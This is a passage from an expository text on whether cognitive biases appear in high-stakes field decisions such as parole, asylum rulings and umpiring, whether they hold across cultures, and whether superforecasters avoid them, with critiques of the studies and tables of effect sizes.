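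Asylum judges were 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant after granting the previous request, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Does the Gambler’s Fallacy Appear in Real-World, High-Stakes Decision Making?* Big Think reports that the fallacy may have affected up to 2% of asylum decisions, and that umpires were 1.5 points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike.

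Cameras record where each ball crossed the plate, so researchers can compare umpires' calls on pitches in the same place and count the mistakes. This accounts for the possibility that pitchers aim wider after a strike, in which case umpires would be right to call fewer strikes. The loan officers' decisions came from a controlled field experiment in India, as Chen and colleagues explained in an early draft, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary lending. But the experimenters could compare approvals with how the loans had turned out. Asylum decisions can't be checked this way, because nobody can look up which applicants deserved protection.

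A judge might also have a quota in mind, or want to treat the applicants on a given day fairly. Chen and colleagues found that these explanations fit the evidence less well, but they could not rule out contrast effects, in which an ordinary application looks weak because it follows a strong one. A contrast effect would still be a bias, because the strength of one refugee's story has no bearing on the next refugee's claim.

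The effect was weaker among more experienced decision-makers and those with stronger incentives to be accurate. It was stronger after longer streaks and when consecutive cases were similar or close in time. In slides from 2015, Chen and colleagues estimated that it reversed up to 5% of decisions.

### Football teams, contestants, bidders and fund managers

In the American football draft, teams take turns choosing new players, and they can trade an early turn for several later ones. Massey and Thaler (2013), in *The Loser's Curse*, compared what teams gave up for each turn in these trades with what the chosen players were later worth beyond their salaries. Teams gave up too much for the earliest turns, apparently because they overrated their ability to tell which player would be the best. A famous newcomer might also bring in money that measures of performance miss. Shirt sales are a poor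 explanation, since the league shares most of its merchandise income among the teams, but extra ticket sales are harder to rule out.

The television game *Deal or No Deal* comes closer to a laboratory gamble. A contestant owns a closed case containing an unknown prize, opens other cases to eliminate prizes, and can stop at any point by accepting a cash offer. Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008), in *Deal or No Deal?*, studied 151 contestants from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. Contestants took more risks after unusually good luck and after eliminating the large prizes they had hoped for. The unlucky contestants were playing for less by then, which could explain their choices, since people may reasonably gamble more freely with small sums. To test this explanation, the researchers ran classroom versions in which one group played for ten times as much as another. The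 two groups made similar choices, which suggests that people were comparing the remaining prizes with what they had expected to win.

Art auctions offer a test of anchoring. A painting's last sale price may influence bidders, but a high price may also reflect qualities that a catalogue doesn't describe. In *Anchoring Effects*, Beggs and Graddy (2009) used changes in the market to separate the effect of the old price from that of quality. If one of two equally good paintings last sold in a boom and the other in a slump, and the first now sells for more, the old price itself is the likely reason. Beggs and Graddy found strong anchoring in sales of both Impressionist and contemporary art, though they had to estimate quality from past prices, and errors in that estimate could look like anchoring.

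Professional fund managers can be skilled at one decision and poor at a closely related one. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2023) studied institutional portfolios averaging $573 million. The shares managers bought did well, but the managers would have earned roughly half to one percentage point more a year by choosing at random which of their other shares to sell. Random selling is a useful standard because it requires no theory of what each share was worth. Managers sold much better on days when companies announced their earnings, which suggests that they could choose well when they focused on what they owned, and that needing cash quickly for a purchase was not the only reason they sold poorly.

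### Parole before and after a meal

The best-known field result on judges comes from Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, recorded 1,112 rulings over 50 days by eight judges, who had an average of 22 years' experience. A morning snack and lunch divided each day into three sessions. Judges approved about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none at the end. Danziger and colleagues speculated that making a series of decisions tires judges until they choose the easiest option, leaving things as they are.

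A meal break shouldn't affect a prisoner's chances, but a difference in rulings before and after one is evidence of bias only if the two groups of prisoners were similar. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were. Judges chose when to stop without knowing the details of the next case, and lawyers waited in a room where they couldn't follow the proceedings. The seriousness of the crime, the time served and the number of previous sentences showed no pattern that would explain the fall in favorable rulings.

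Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, who interviewed people involved in the hearings, disagreed. They reported that boards tried to finish the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually went last. In their data, prisoners succeeded 35% of the time with a lawyer and 15% without one, so this order would lower the approval rate even if the judges never tired. But it can't explain the whole decline, because going from only represented prisoners to only unrepresented ones would lower the rate by 20 points, and the actual fall was about 65.

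Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found a less obvious problem. Approvals took 7.4 minutes on average and refusals 5.2. Suppose for simplicity that every approval takes seven minutes and every refusal five, and that a judge has six minutes left before lunch. If she can tell from the size of a file that a case will be long, she leaves it until after lunch. The last case before lunch will then always be a refusal, and the one she postponed will often be an approval, even though she decides every case on its merits.

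Glöckner simulated an unbiased judge who worked at the speeds in the original study and avoided starting cases that would overrun. The simulated approvals fell in much the same way as the real ones. When he removed the judge's ability to guess how long the next case would take, the fall was only about 15%, and it depended on omitting the last 5% of cases in each session from the graph, as the original study did. His explanation therefore requires the judges or their staff to have some foresight, which Danziger and colleagues say they lacked.

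The size of the original effect is itself suspicious. Glöckner calculated that a fall from 65% to 5% equals almost two standard deviations. When 23 laboratories tested mental depletion on 2,142 people, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A morning of parole hearings may be more tiring than a laboratory task, but it would have to be far more tiring to explain such a large fall.

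Two of the original researchers returned to the question in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which used new records from the same setting to analyse 804 rulings made between 2005 and 2008. Approval fell from 60% to about 30% over a session, a much smaller drop than in the 2011 study. After adjustment for differences between prisoners, each later place in the queue reduced the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, or about 12 points between the first case and the tenth. Some of the difference between the studies may come from their treatment of postponed cases, which became more common as a session went on. The 2011 study counted these as refusals, while the main analysis in 2025 left them out.

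Meier and colleagues confirmed that the first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer. Prisoners with lawyers were 18 points more likely to get parole, so this imbalance would explain a gap of only about three points (0.17 × 18). The decline in parole rates over a session appeared both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without. Under Glöckner's explanation, long cases should cluster at the start of sessions, but they did not. The decline shrank but did not disappear when the researchers dropped the first three or the last three cases.

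These tests make the rival explanations less likely, but they don't establish that the order was random, and accounts of how it was set are hard to reconcile. According to the 2011 study, lawyers' arrival times almost always determined the order. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service had set it at random, while the critics' interviewees said prisoners were grouped by prison.

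The new study's main result gives another reason for doubt. Meier and colleagues used the order of cases to estimate how release affects reoffending. They found that among prisoners whose release depended on their place in the queue, parole reduced the chance of returning to prison by 64 percentage points. For that to be true, at least 64% of these prisoners must return if refused parole, and hardly any if released. Among all the prisoners who served their full terms, 50% returned. The margin of error is wide enough that the true reduction could be as small as 13 points. But we would also see this result if riskier prisoners tended to appear later and the files did not fully record the difference, because judges would refuse those prisoners more often and more of them would reoffend.

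Prisoners who appeared later in a session did worse, and the order itself may have contributed. This doesn't establish the popular claim that hungry judges refuse parole, because nobody measured the judges' hunger, and a break also brings rest and perhaps a new group of prisoners. Judges elsewhere don't necessarily become harsher as they work through their cases. Meier and colleagues cite a study of asylum judges who were less likely to grant the earlier applications of the day.

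### Why the effects in the field look small

Apart from the parole results, the differences in these records are much smaller than those in classic experiments.

| Decision | Feature that should not matter | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Students choosing a disease programme | Lives saved or deaths | 50 |
| Legislators choosing a disease programme | Lives saved or deaths | 39 |
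| Parole, 2011 study | Place in the session | about 65 |
| Parole, 2025 study | Place in the session | about 30 |
| Asylum | Previous applicant succeeded | 3.3 |
| Professional golf putts | Birdie or par | about 2 |
| Bypass surgery | Just before or after turning 80 | 1.7 |
| Umpires' calls | Previous call was a strike | 1.5 |
| Tests for blood clots | Recent diagnosis of a clot | 1.4 |

Experience and incentives probably explain some of the contrast, since both were associated with less streak avoidance. But field effects would be smaller even if professionals were as biased as students. Experimenters choose problems in which the options are closely balanced, so a small bias can change the answer. Most real cases are not that close. If a bias reverses half of closely balanced decisions, and 4% of a judge's cases are closely balanced, it changes only 2% of the judge's decisions.

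The features are also weaker. The disease problem replaces one complete description of the options with another, whereas a surgeon who reads that a patient is 80 also sees scans, test results and a medical history. When a decision is rare, a small difference in percentage points can be a large proportional change. The drop in bypass surgery is only 1.7 percentage points, but that is about a quarter of the operations.

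Some field effects are large. Britain's tax authority wrote to people who had ignored requests to repay benefits, telling them it would now treat silence as an active choice. Repayment rates roughly doubled, according to the Association for Psychological Science's account of List's work. But the letter may have made people expect consequences, so paying could have been a sensible response. List thinks staying silent can be a strategy rather than a bias.

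Published field effects may also be too large, because journals favour positive findings and researchers can test many irrelevant features, such as the effects of weather, football results, birthdays and mealtimes on court decisions. If a researcher runs independent tests on 20 features that have no effect, the chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the 5% level is 64%. Heyes and Saberian reported in 2019 that American immigration judges granted fewer applications on hot days, but the effect disappeared when Holger Spamann later corrected errors in the data and added more years. Chance is very unlikely to explain the golf result, which is based on 2.5 million putts, but a large sample doesn't rule out the possibility that golfers learned from the approach shot. The bypass surgery researchers checked six neighbouring birthdays, which makes a chance finding less likely.

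Even a real effect of this size is little help in judging any one decision. Of every 1,000 patients admitted just after turning 80, about 947 did not have a bypass. If bias explains the whole gap, around 17 of those 947 would have had one had they been admitted two weeks earlier. Someone who blamed the birthday whenever one of these patients went without a bypass would be wrong about 98% of the time.

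## Asking whether the effect holds in other countries and cultures

Most of these field records come from the United States, Europe or Israel, as do nearly all participants in psychology experiments. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) cites a count of participants in studies published in leading journals in six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007. Of these participants, 68% were in the United States and 96% were in Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates.

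Henrich and colleagues then reviewed studies comparing different populations and found that people from WEIRD societies were often at one extreme. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In tests in 16 societies, American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. The difference may arise because people who grow up among square corners learn to read such angles as signs of depth.

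Behaviour in the ultimatum game also varies across societies. Proposers in industrialised countries typically offer 40% to 50% of the money, and responders often refuse less than about 30%. In some of the smallest societies, proposers offered little and responders accepted it. In almost half of the societies in one project, people also became more willing to refuse when offers were too generous, which American students don't do.

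Neither of these striking differences involves the errors in the classic tasks. Refusing an unfair offer is not a mistake in probability, and two societies could have different norms about sharing but neglect base rates equally. Henrich and colleagues expect people everywhere to share much of their psychology, but they argue that researchers can't tell which parts are shared if they test only one kind of person.

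The 96% figure is therefore a reason to doubt whether effects hold elsewhere, but it doesn't show that any particular effect varies. If a framing effect is 40 percentage points in America, researchers who test only Americans will find 40 points whether the effect is the same everywhere or zero in the rest of the world. Applying their result to Chinese officials without further evidence would be a guess, and so would dismissing it because the participants were American.

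Reported differences between cultures can also fail to replicate. Henrich and colleagues describe many studies in which Westerners paid more attention to single objects and rules, and East Asians to context and relationships. The University of the Philippines describes a later study at several sites that did not find the expected split between East and West. Filipino and Slovak participants had very similar results.

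### Twenty-eight findings in 36 countries

In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein and colleagues repeated 28 published psychology findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Each test used about half of the samples. Fifteen of the findings replicated, and 11 of the 28 effects varied between samples more than chance would explain.

Klein and colleagues also scored each country on how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic it was, and split the countries into two groups at the average score. After they corrected for the number of tests, only three of the 28 effects differed between the groups.

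This is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks. An effect that doesn't exist anywhere can't be larger in one country than another, so the 13 findings that failed to hold up are little help in judging whether culture matters. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, found other problems with the study. Americans made up 39% of its participants, and every sample came from a university or from MTurk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Its division into two groups put Chile with Germany and Sweden rather than with Uruguay and Costa Rica. In simulations, a study designed this way had little chance of detecting cultural differences.

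The choice of effects matters too. Gervais (2021), in *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory*, points out that the 28 findings were an idiosyncratic selection. A better test would start with effects that some theory of culture predicts will vary, then compare populations that differ in the relevant way.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the WEIRD paper, then reanalysed the data with better measures of cultural distance. The differences grew slightly, but the conclusions barely changed. Since these critics had strong reason to look for variation, *Many Labs 2* is reasonable evidence that students and online workers in different countries respond alike to the effects it tested. It isn't evidence about people who have never been to a university or worked online.

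### Choices about risk and time

Other projects repeated classic decision problems in many countries. The largest set concerns prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of choice under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, are loss averse, and give small probabilities too much weight. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues, 2020) reused the original choices, which Kahneman and Tversky had arranged into 13 contrasts. Each contrast compares choices to expose a departure from the standard theory of rational choice, such as the strong preference for certainty that also appears in the Allais problem.

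The 4,098 participants came from 19 countries and answered in 13 languages, with amounts of money adjusted to local currencies. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues replicated the original results for 94% of the items and 12 of the 13 contrasts, and in some countries all 13 contrasts held. Some effects were weaker than in 1979, but culture may not be the reason, since first reports of an effect often exaggerate its size.

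*Risk Preferences Around the World* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2020) reports a survey in 53 countries. In every country, people on average avoided risk when they stood to gain and sought it when they stood to lose, but how strongly they avoided risk differed considerably between countries.

Choices between money now and money later show a similar pattern. Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, tested 13,629 people in 61 countries for five kinds of inconsistency, such as demanding a higher rate of return to wait for a small sum than for a large one. They found these inconsistencies throughout the sample, and people with lower incomes did not differ significantly from the rest.

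But Ruggeri and colleagues found more extreme or inconsistent choices in countries with high inflation, greater inequality and worse financial conditions. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Economic Inequality and Instability Impacts Long-Term Decision-Making Around the World* gives an example of the kind of choice participants faced, between $500 today and $550 in 12 months. If prices rise by 30% in those 12 months, $550 will buy only what $423 buys now, so taking the $500 is sensible. Some of what looks like impatience in those countries may be a correct judgment about the local economy.

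People in different countries may choose more alike when they learn about their options from experience than when they read about them. *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries* (2024) reports an experiment that tested whether 561 people judged a reward by comparing it with the alternatives presented with it. Someone who does this may overrate a mediocre option because it appeared beside a terrible one. The effect appeared in all 11 countries, but when the same people chose between lotteries described in advance, their aversion to risk varied by country.

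### How much the size varies

The best-known estimates of loss aversion came from 25 graduate students at an elite American university, as the blog Healthcare Economist (2024) notes. Since then, Brown and colleagues have collected 607 estimates from 150 articles, but 42% of the studies came from Europe and 30% from North America.

Wang, Rieger and Hens (2020), in *The Impact of Culture on Loss Aversion*, used the 53-country survey and found that loss aversion was greater in countries that scored higher on individualism, acceptance of unequal power, and an emphasis on competition and achievement. Xie, Hwang and Pantelous, in *Loss aversion around the world*, inferred loss aversion from how pension funds in 31 countries divided their money between assets. Their estimates were similar to those from the survey, which is encouraging because they are based on real investments. Of the cultural measures,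 however, only individualism was positively related to loss aversion. The law also often limits what a pension fund may hold, so what looks like loss aversion could be caution imposed by a regulator.

These differences are unlikely to be only noise from one survey. *The Cultural Geography of Choice* (190researchblog) describes work by Becker and colleagues in which countries kept similar rankings on risk and patience across several large international datasets.

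Explaining the rankings is much harder, because researchers can't randomly assign people to a culture, and countries that differ in individualism also differ in wealth, schooling and language. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (2025) found that theories of culture mostly predicted how much people in different countries favoured their own group, but failed to predict the eye movements that showed how people reached their choices. A theory can therefore correctly predict which countries show more of a bias without correctly explaining why.

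People within one country can differ as much as countries do. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman and colleagues (2025) ran three surveys with a total of 3,000 people chosen to represent the American population. About half accepted gambles that would lose money on average, such as an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Earlier studies, mostly of students and other laboratory samples, had found that 70% to 90% of participants were loss averse. Experts had also predicted much more loss aversion than the surveys showed.

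A result from American students can therefore be a poor guide to Americans in general. This doesn't make the general public more rational than students, because accepting a gamble that loses a dollar on average is not a good decision. In an earlier paper from the project, *Loss Attitudes in the US Population*, loss aversion was more common among people with higher cognitive ability. Students may therefore be a better guide to highly educated officials than a representative sample, at least for this bias.

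### The Hadza and the endowment effect

A bias can also be missing altogether in some groups. The best evidence comes from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers who live around Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania. Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, gave each of 91 Hadza adults a packet of biscuits and offered to swap it for a different one, then did the same with lighters. As in List's tests on card traders, people without an endowment effect should swap about half the time.

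Hadza in remote camps swapped 53% of the time. Those in camps near the village of Mangola, where tourists often visit and buy bows and arrows, swapped 25% of the time. The 25% rate is close to the 21% among people at List's card show who had received no encouragement to trade.

Both groups are Hadza and share largely the same culture, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing, say, Americans and Japanese. Migration could explain the gap only if nearly all the Hadza who were attached to their possessions had moved closer to the village, and migration between the regions seems to be rare. Only 3.8% of the social ties among people in the camps east and west of the lake crossed from one side to the other.

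Apicella and colleagues also addressed Plott and Zeiler's objection that the effect comes from the experimental procedure. In one version, a coin toss in front of the participants decided which item was theirs, and they held neither item until they had chosen. The gap between the two regions was still 21 percentage points. The study's main weakness is that it covered only eight camps. After allowing for distance from the village, the overall gap was still 29 points but only marginally significant.

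Apicella and colleagues can't tell whether markets create the bias, because the Hadza near Mangola had met new goods, paid work and Western visitors as well as buying and selling, and any of these could have mattered. Sharing customs in the remote camps may also suppress the bias. A Hadza with two knives can expect someone with none to ask for one, and so has little reason to become attached to the second.

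List's experiment seems to show the opposite, because more trading weakened the effect. Both results could be right if people acquire the bias when they first live with private property and prices, and lose it after a lot of practice at trading. Nobody has followed the same people through both stages. The Hadza result rules out a universal endowment effect, but it gives little reason to expect the effect to be absent in any industrialised country.

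A single failed replication abroad is weak evidence that a bias is absent there. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) notes that researchers working with Polish-speaking participants had failed to reproduce one of the classic findings on throwing good money after bad. The failure could reflect a cultural difference, chance, a poor translation or a flaw in the original finding. Researchers could separate these explanations by using the same materials in several countries at once.

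### Modest but too certain

Cultural differences in overconfidence depend on how overconfidence is defined. Henrich and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of American professors rated themselves as better than average. People in East Asia tend to show little of this self-flattery, and sometimes show the reverse. This doesn't mean that Chinese or Japanese forecasters are less likely to give probabilities that are too extreme, which is a different kind of overconfidence.

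Moore, Dev and Goncharova (2018), in *Cultural Differences in Overconfidence*, found almost the opposite. They compared participants from traditionally individualistic and collectivistic cultures on three measures of overconfidence. The groups did not differ systematically in overestimating their own performance or in ranking themselves too highly against other people. But participants from collectivistic cultures were more prone to overprecision (being too sure that their answers were right), which is the kind of overconfidence that matters for calibration.

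A brief conference report is weak evidence for a claim about whole cultures, and "collectivistic" covers very different societies. People can also be both modest and badly calibrated. An analyst can believe she is the weakest forecaster in her office and still assign a 95% probability to events that happen 70% of the time. The officials in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* came from more than forty countries and were badly overconfident, although most of those countries are Western.

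### Who is missing from global samples

Adding countries to a study doesn't necessarily add the kinds of people that earlier studies left out. A student in São Paulo who answers an online survey may have more in common with a student in Chicago than with a farmer in her own country. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that more than 700 million adults have never been to school. Some recent studies recruited only Americans, including *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* (2025), which found its participants through an online platform and repeated Thaler's problems on how people mentally sort their money.

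*The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups* measured ten biases in nearly 5,000 people from 27 countries and focused on 1,458 who had low incomes or had grown up in disadvantaged households. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health reports that poor decisions were equally common in all income groups. This counts against the idea that only better-off people have these biases. But the participants all answered online, and none of the 27 countries was in Africa. The students in Nairobi who struggled with base rates provide some evidence from Africa, though they too were at a university.

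Few studies cover people further from schools and cities, but they suggest that the shared direction in the 53-country survey may not extend to everyone. In one comparison that Henrich and colleagues describe, people in two industrialised populations avoided risk when they could win money, while people in two small-scale societies sought it. In another, small-scale farmers in Uganda departed from the standard theory of choice in the opposite way from students. Students tend to treat a small probability as larger than it is, whereas the farmers chose as if it were smaller.

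Researchers also have to make sure they are measuring the same thing in each place. A student may see a gamble on paper as a familiar puzzle, while a farmer may see it as a strange offer from an outsider. If the farmer refuses because he doesn't trust the person offering it, researchers learn little about how he weighs probabilities.

### Officials in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

The lack of farmers in the samples is a serious problem for claims about humanity, but it matters much less for claims about senior officials or engineers, almost all of whom have spent years in universities. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that higher education and high status may make people in different countries more alike. *Many Labs 2* relied heavily on student samples, which makes it weaker as a study of humanity but more relevant to people with degrees.

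Education doesn't remove every cultural difference. Henrich and colleagues cite research in which faculty at Kuwait University reasoned about moral problems differently from typical Western adults. Moral reasoning is not a bias in the sense used here, but the example is a reason not to assume that people with doctorates think alike in every country.

Testing the target group directly is better than any argument from education. Researchers have found biases in legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel, politicians in Chile and family doctors in Istanbul, but none of the experiments described so far tested Chinese officials. Framing effects appear so widely that it is reasonable to expect them among Chinese officials too, but there is no good basis for estimating their size.

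The institutions these people work in probably differ more than their intuitions do. For example, many officials in Brussels work in a second language, which may reduce framing effects. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* describes an experiment by Keysar and colleagues in which people were less influenced by the wording of the disease problem when they read it in a foreign language. This may not hold for someone who has drafted laws in English for 20 years.

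In November 2019, Chinese courts received official guidelines that were meant to make rulings more uniform in disputes over whether a company or its owners must buy back an investor's shares, but the courts continued to disagree. Gao (2026), in *The debiasing paradox*, compares Chinese and American rulings and argues that such guidelines can introduce a new bias by acting as an anchor. But judges are supposed to follow guidance, so a ruling that moves towards it is evidence of bias only if the judge gave the guidance more weight than it deserved.

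Comparing executives and engineers through company records raises a similar problem. Some researchers infer overconfidence in chief executives from how they use their share options, which are rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. *Cognitive Biases and Moral-Regulatory Mechanisms in White-Collar Crime* (2026) warns that how executives use options depends on pay practices and market rules, which vary between countries. A Chinese executive and an American one could be equally overconfident and still use their options differently.

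Customs about disagreement may matter most when people decide together. Henrich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments in 17 societies, which found that people outside the West were more likely to go along with a group that was obviously wrong. Nobody knows whether this holds among senior officials, and customs also vary between offices in the same country. Suppose the analysts in one ministry write down their estimates before a meeting, while those in another wait to hear the director's figure. Even if all the analysts are equally prone to anchoring, the first ministry will have several separate estimates to average, and the second may have little more than the director's.

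## Asking whether trained forecasters are exempt

An agency that distrusts its officials' estimates could turn to people with a record of accurate forecasts. The best-known group comes from tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for hundreds of political and economic events, such as Serbia becoming a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Its forecasters were thousands of online volunteers, who could revise a forecast as often as they liked until the question closed.

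At the end of each year, the Good Judgment Project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams for the next year. Some people picked this way will merely have been lucky. If accuracy were all luck, only about 2% of the superforecasters would reach the top 2% again. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that roughly 70% kept their status, so luck can't be the main explanation.

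But the 70% reflects more than individual skill. Kokotajlo also reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. If scores follow a bell curve, that correlation would keep only about 27% of the top 2% there the following year. The elite teams are probably one reason so many more stayed.

### Selection, teamwork, training and practice

The project randomly assigned some volunteers to training and some to teams, so researchers can separate several causes of accuracy. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, compared the groups' forecasts from 30 days before each question was settled. Untrained people working alone had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.19 for trained people working alone and 0.14 for trained people in teams. Superforecasters scored 0.08, on a somewhat smaller set of questions.

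The first two steps are probably effects of training and teamwork. The last step, from 0.14 to 0.08, is harder to interpret because it reflects both the selection of talented people and whatever they gained from working together. To separate the two effects, the project would have had to leave some superforecasters in ordinary teams.

In less than an hour, the training taught volunteers to start from comparison classes (how often similar events have happened), average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and base-rate neglect. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) summarises the gain in Brier scores as 6% to 11%, although its figure for the second year is 12%. Friedman's two-minute warning to security officials improved their scores by about 6%, so short training can help people with different jobs.

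Some of the gain may have come from the extra attention trained volunteers gave each question. In the third year, they made an average of 4.3 forecasts per question, while untrained volunteers made 1.9. Someone who revises a forecast after reading the latest news will score better even if their judgment hasn't improved. Chang and colleagues also counted only people who had attempted more than 30 questions, so the training could have changed who attempted enough questions to be counted.

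In the fourth year, trained volunteers ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes were more accurate than the rest. Kokotajlo wonders whether questions with an obvious comparison class are easier, but Chang and colleagues say they adjusted the scores for difficulty, which should remove much of that effect.

Experience alone seems to have done little to improve accuracy. In the second year, untrained volunteers who had already spent a year in the tournament scored no better than untrained newcomers, and in the third year they did slightly worse. They could see their scores and rankings, much like the bridge players who knew their past results and stayed overconfident. Practice on a particular question looked more useful, since people who revised their forecasts more often were more accurate. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving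 the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, call frequent revision the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy. But nobody randomly assigned people to revise more, and the most committed volunteers may have been better forecasters anyway.

### Superforecasters on the classic problems

A good record on political forecasts doesn't show how someone would do on the classic tests of cognitive bias. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave such tests to superforecasters, ordinary forecasters from the same tournaments and University of Pennsylvania undergraduates.

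Five of the problems required Bayes' rule. One was the mammography problem, and another had the same form but concerned cracked engine parts. In the urn problem, a die roll determines which of two urns a ball comes from, and the solver infers the urn from the ball's colour. The cookie problem does the same with two jars. In the HIV problem, 10 of 1,000 people have the virus and test positive, and 40 test positive without having it, so someone who tests positive has a 20% chance of being infected.

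The other three tasks tested whether people look for useful evidence. In the task on congruence bias, a patient has an 80% chance of disease A and a 20% chance of disease B. One test is positive in 90% of patients with A and 20% of those without it. The other is positive in 90% of patients with B and 10% of those without it. Congruence bias is preferring the first test because it is more likely to give a positive result for the favoured diagnosis. The second test is slightly better, because a doctor who treats the likelier disease after seeing the result will be right 90% of the time with the second test and 88% with the first.

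Information bias is wanting information that can't change the decision. Here the patient has an 80% chance of one disease, and the only available test distinguishes between two others. The first disease remains the most likely whatever the result, so there is no reason to order the test.

In the last task, one of two enemy teams has sent a coded message by radio, and participants may look up two of four facts: how often each team uses that code and how often each uses that radio frequency. Knowing that the red team uses the code 90% of the time is little help without the same figure for the blue team. It is therefore more useful to look up the same feature for both teams, which people picking at random would do a third of the time.

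| Task | Superforecasters correct | Ordinary forecasters correct | Undergraduates correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Engine parts | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Cookies | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Avoiding congruence bias | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Avoiding information bias | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Choosing a useful pair of facts | 41% | 36% | 32% |

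Superforecasters scored highest on every task, and on all five Bayesian problems their lead over both other groups was too large to be explained by chance. Chance could explain their lead over ordinary forecasters on information bias and their lead over both groups in choosing a useful pair of facts.

Most superforecasters got the mammography problem wrong. Those who did were off by an average of 44 percentage points, compared with 52 for the ordinary forecasters who got it wrong and 47 for the undergraduates. Across the five problems, superforecasters who erred were about as far off as anyone else who did. This comparison is a little unfair to superforecasters because it excludes everyone who answered correctly, which on the mammography problem was 40% of superforecasters but only 11% of undergraduates. Still, it suggests that superforecasters more often know the method, but guess no better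 than others when they don't.

As with the Nairobi students, the form of the problem mattered a great deal. Undergraduates did slightly better on the HIV problem than superforecasters did on the mammography problem. The HIV problem gives the numbers of true and false positives directly.

The cause of the differences between the groups is unclear. The forecasters were 37 on average and all had degrees, while the undergraduates were about 20. The ordinary forecasters are a better comparison, but they had worked alone and without the project's training, which covered base rates. Superforecasters also scored higher on intelligence tests than the average forecaster. The comparison therefore can't show whether forecasting reduced people's bias or whether those who became superforecasters were less biased to begin with.

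Those who answered may not be typical either. The Bayesian problems were in a second survey, which 52% of the superforecasters and 47% of the ordinary forecasters completed. The earlier survey, with the other three tasks, had response rates of 69% and 48%. If people who enjoy probability puzzles were more likely to reply, superforecasters as a whole would do worse than the table suggests. None of the tasks tested anchoring, sunk costs or framing. Kokotajlo quotes Mellers as saying that superforecasters are a little less sensitive to framing, but gives no figures.

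### Three months or six

Scope sensitivity means changing a forecast when the period or quantity in the question changes. A government is more likely to fall within six months than within three, because the longer period includes the shorter one. During the Syrian civil war, Mellers asked some forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime was to fall within three months, and asked others about six months.

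On the Syrian question, ordinary forecasters gave average answers of 40% for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters gave 15% and 24%. If the risk is the same in each three-month period, a 15% chance over three months implies 28% over six (1 − 0.85²), and a 40% chance implies 64%. The superforecasters' answers were nearly consistent, but the ordinary forecasters hardly seem to have considered the deadline. This question was an extreme case; on others, ordinary forecasters did adjust for the length of the period, though less than they should have.

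Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, compares this error to thinking that a deadly flood caused by an earthquake and a collapsing dam is more likely than a deadly flood from any cause. In both cases, people judge how convincing the story is rather than how probable the event is. Tetlock says that learning to notice this is an important part of forecasters' training. Every question in the tournament had a deadline, so this tests superforecasters on a familiar kind of problem, unlike the puzzles about cookies and urns.

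### Less bias, more information or less noise

Satopää and colleagues built a statistical model to find out why some groups forecast better than others. The model separates bias, information and noise, which they illustrate with a forecaster estimating the chance that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. Without further information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias. One who learns the result of the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, which is information. One who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first will also say 50% or 0%, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

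For the tournament, Satopää and colleagues defined bias as a tendency to overestimate or underestimate the chance that things would change. Such changes happened in about a fifth of the questions. They estimated the following values for forecasts made 30 days before a question was settled:

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Resulting reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (0 is none) | 0.36 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
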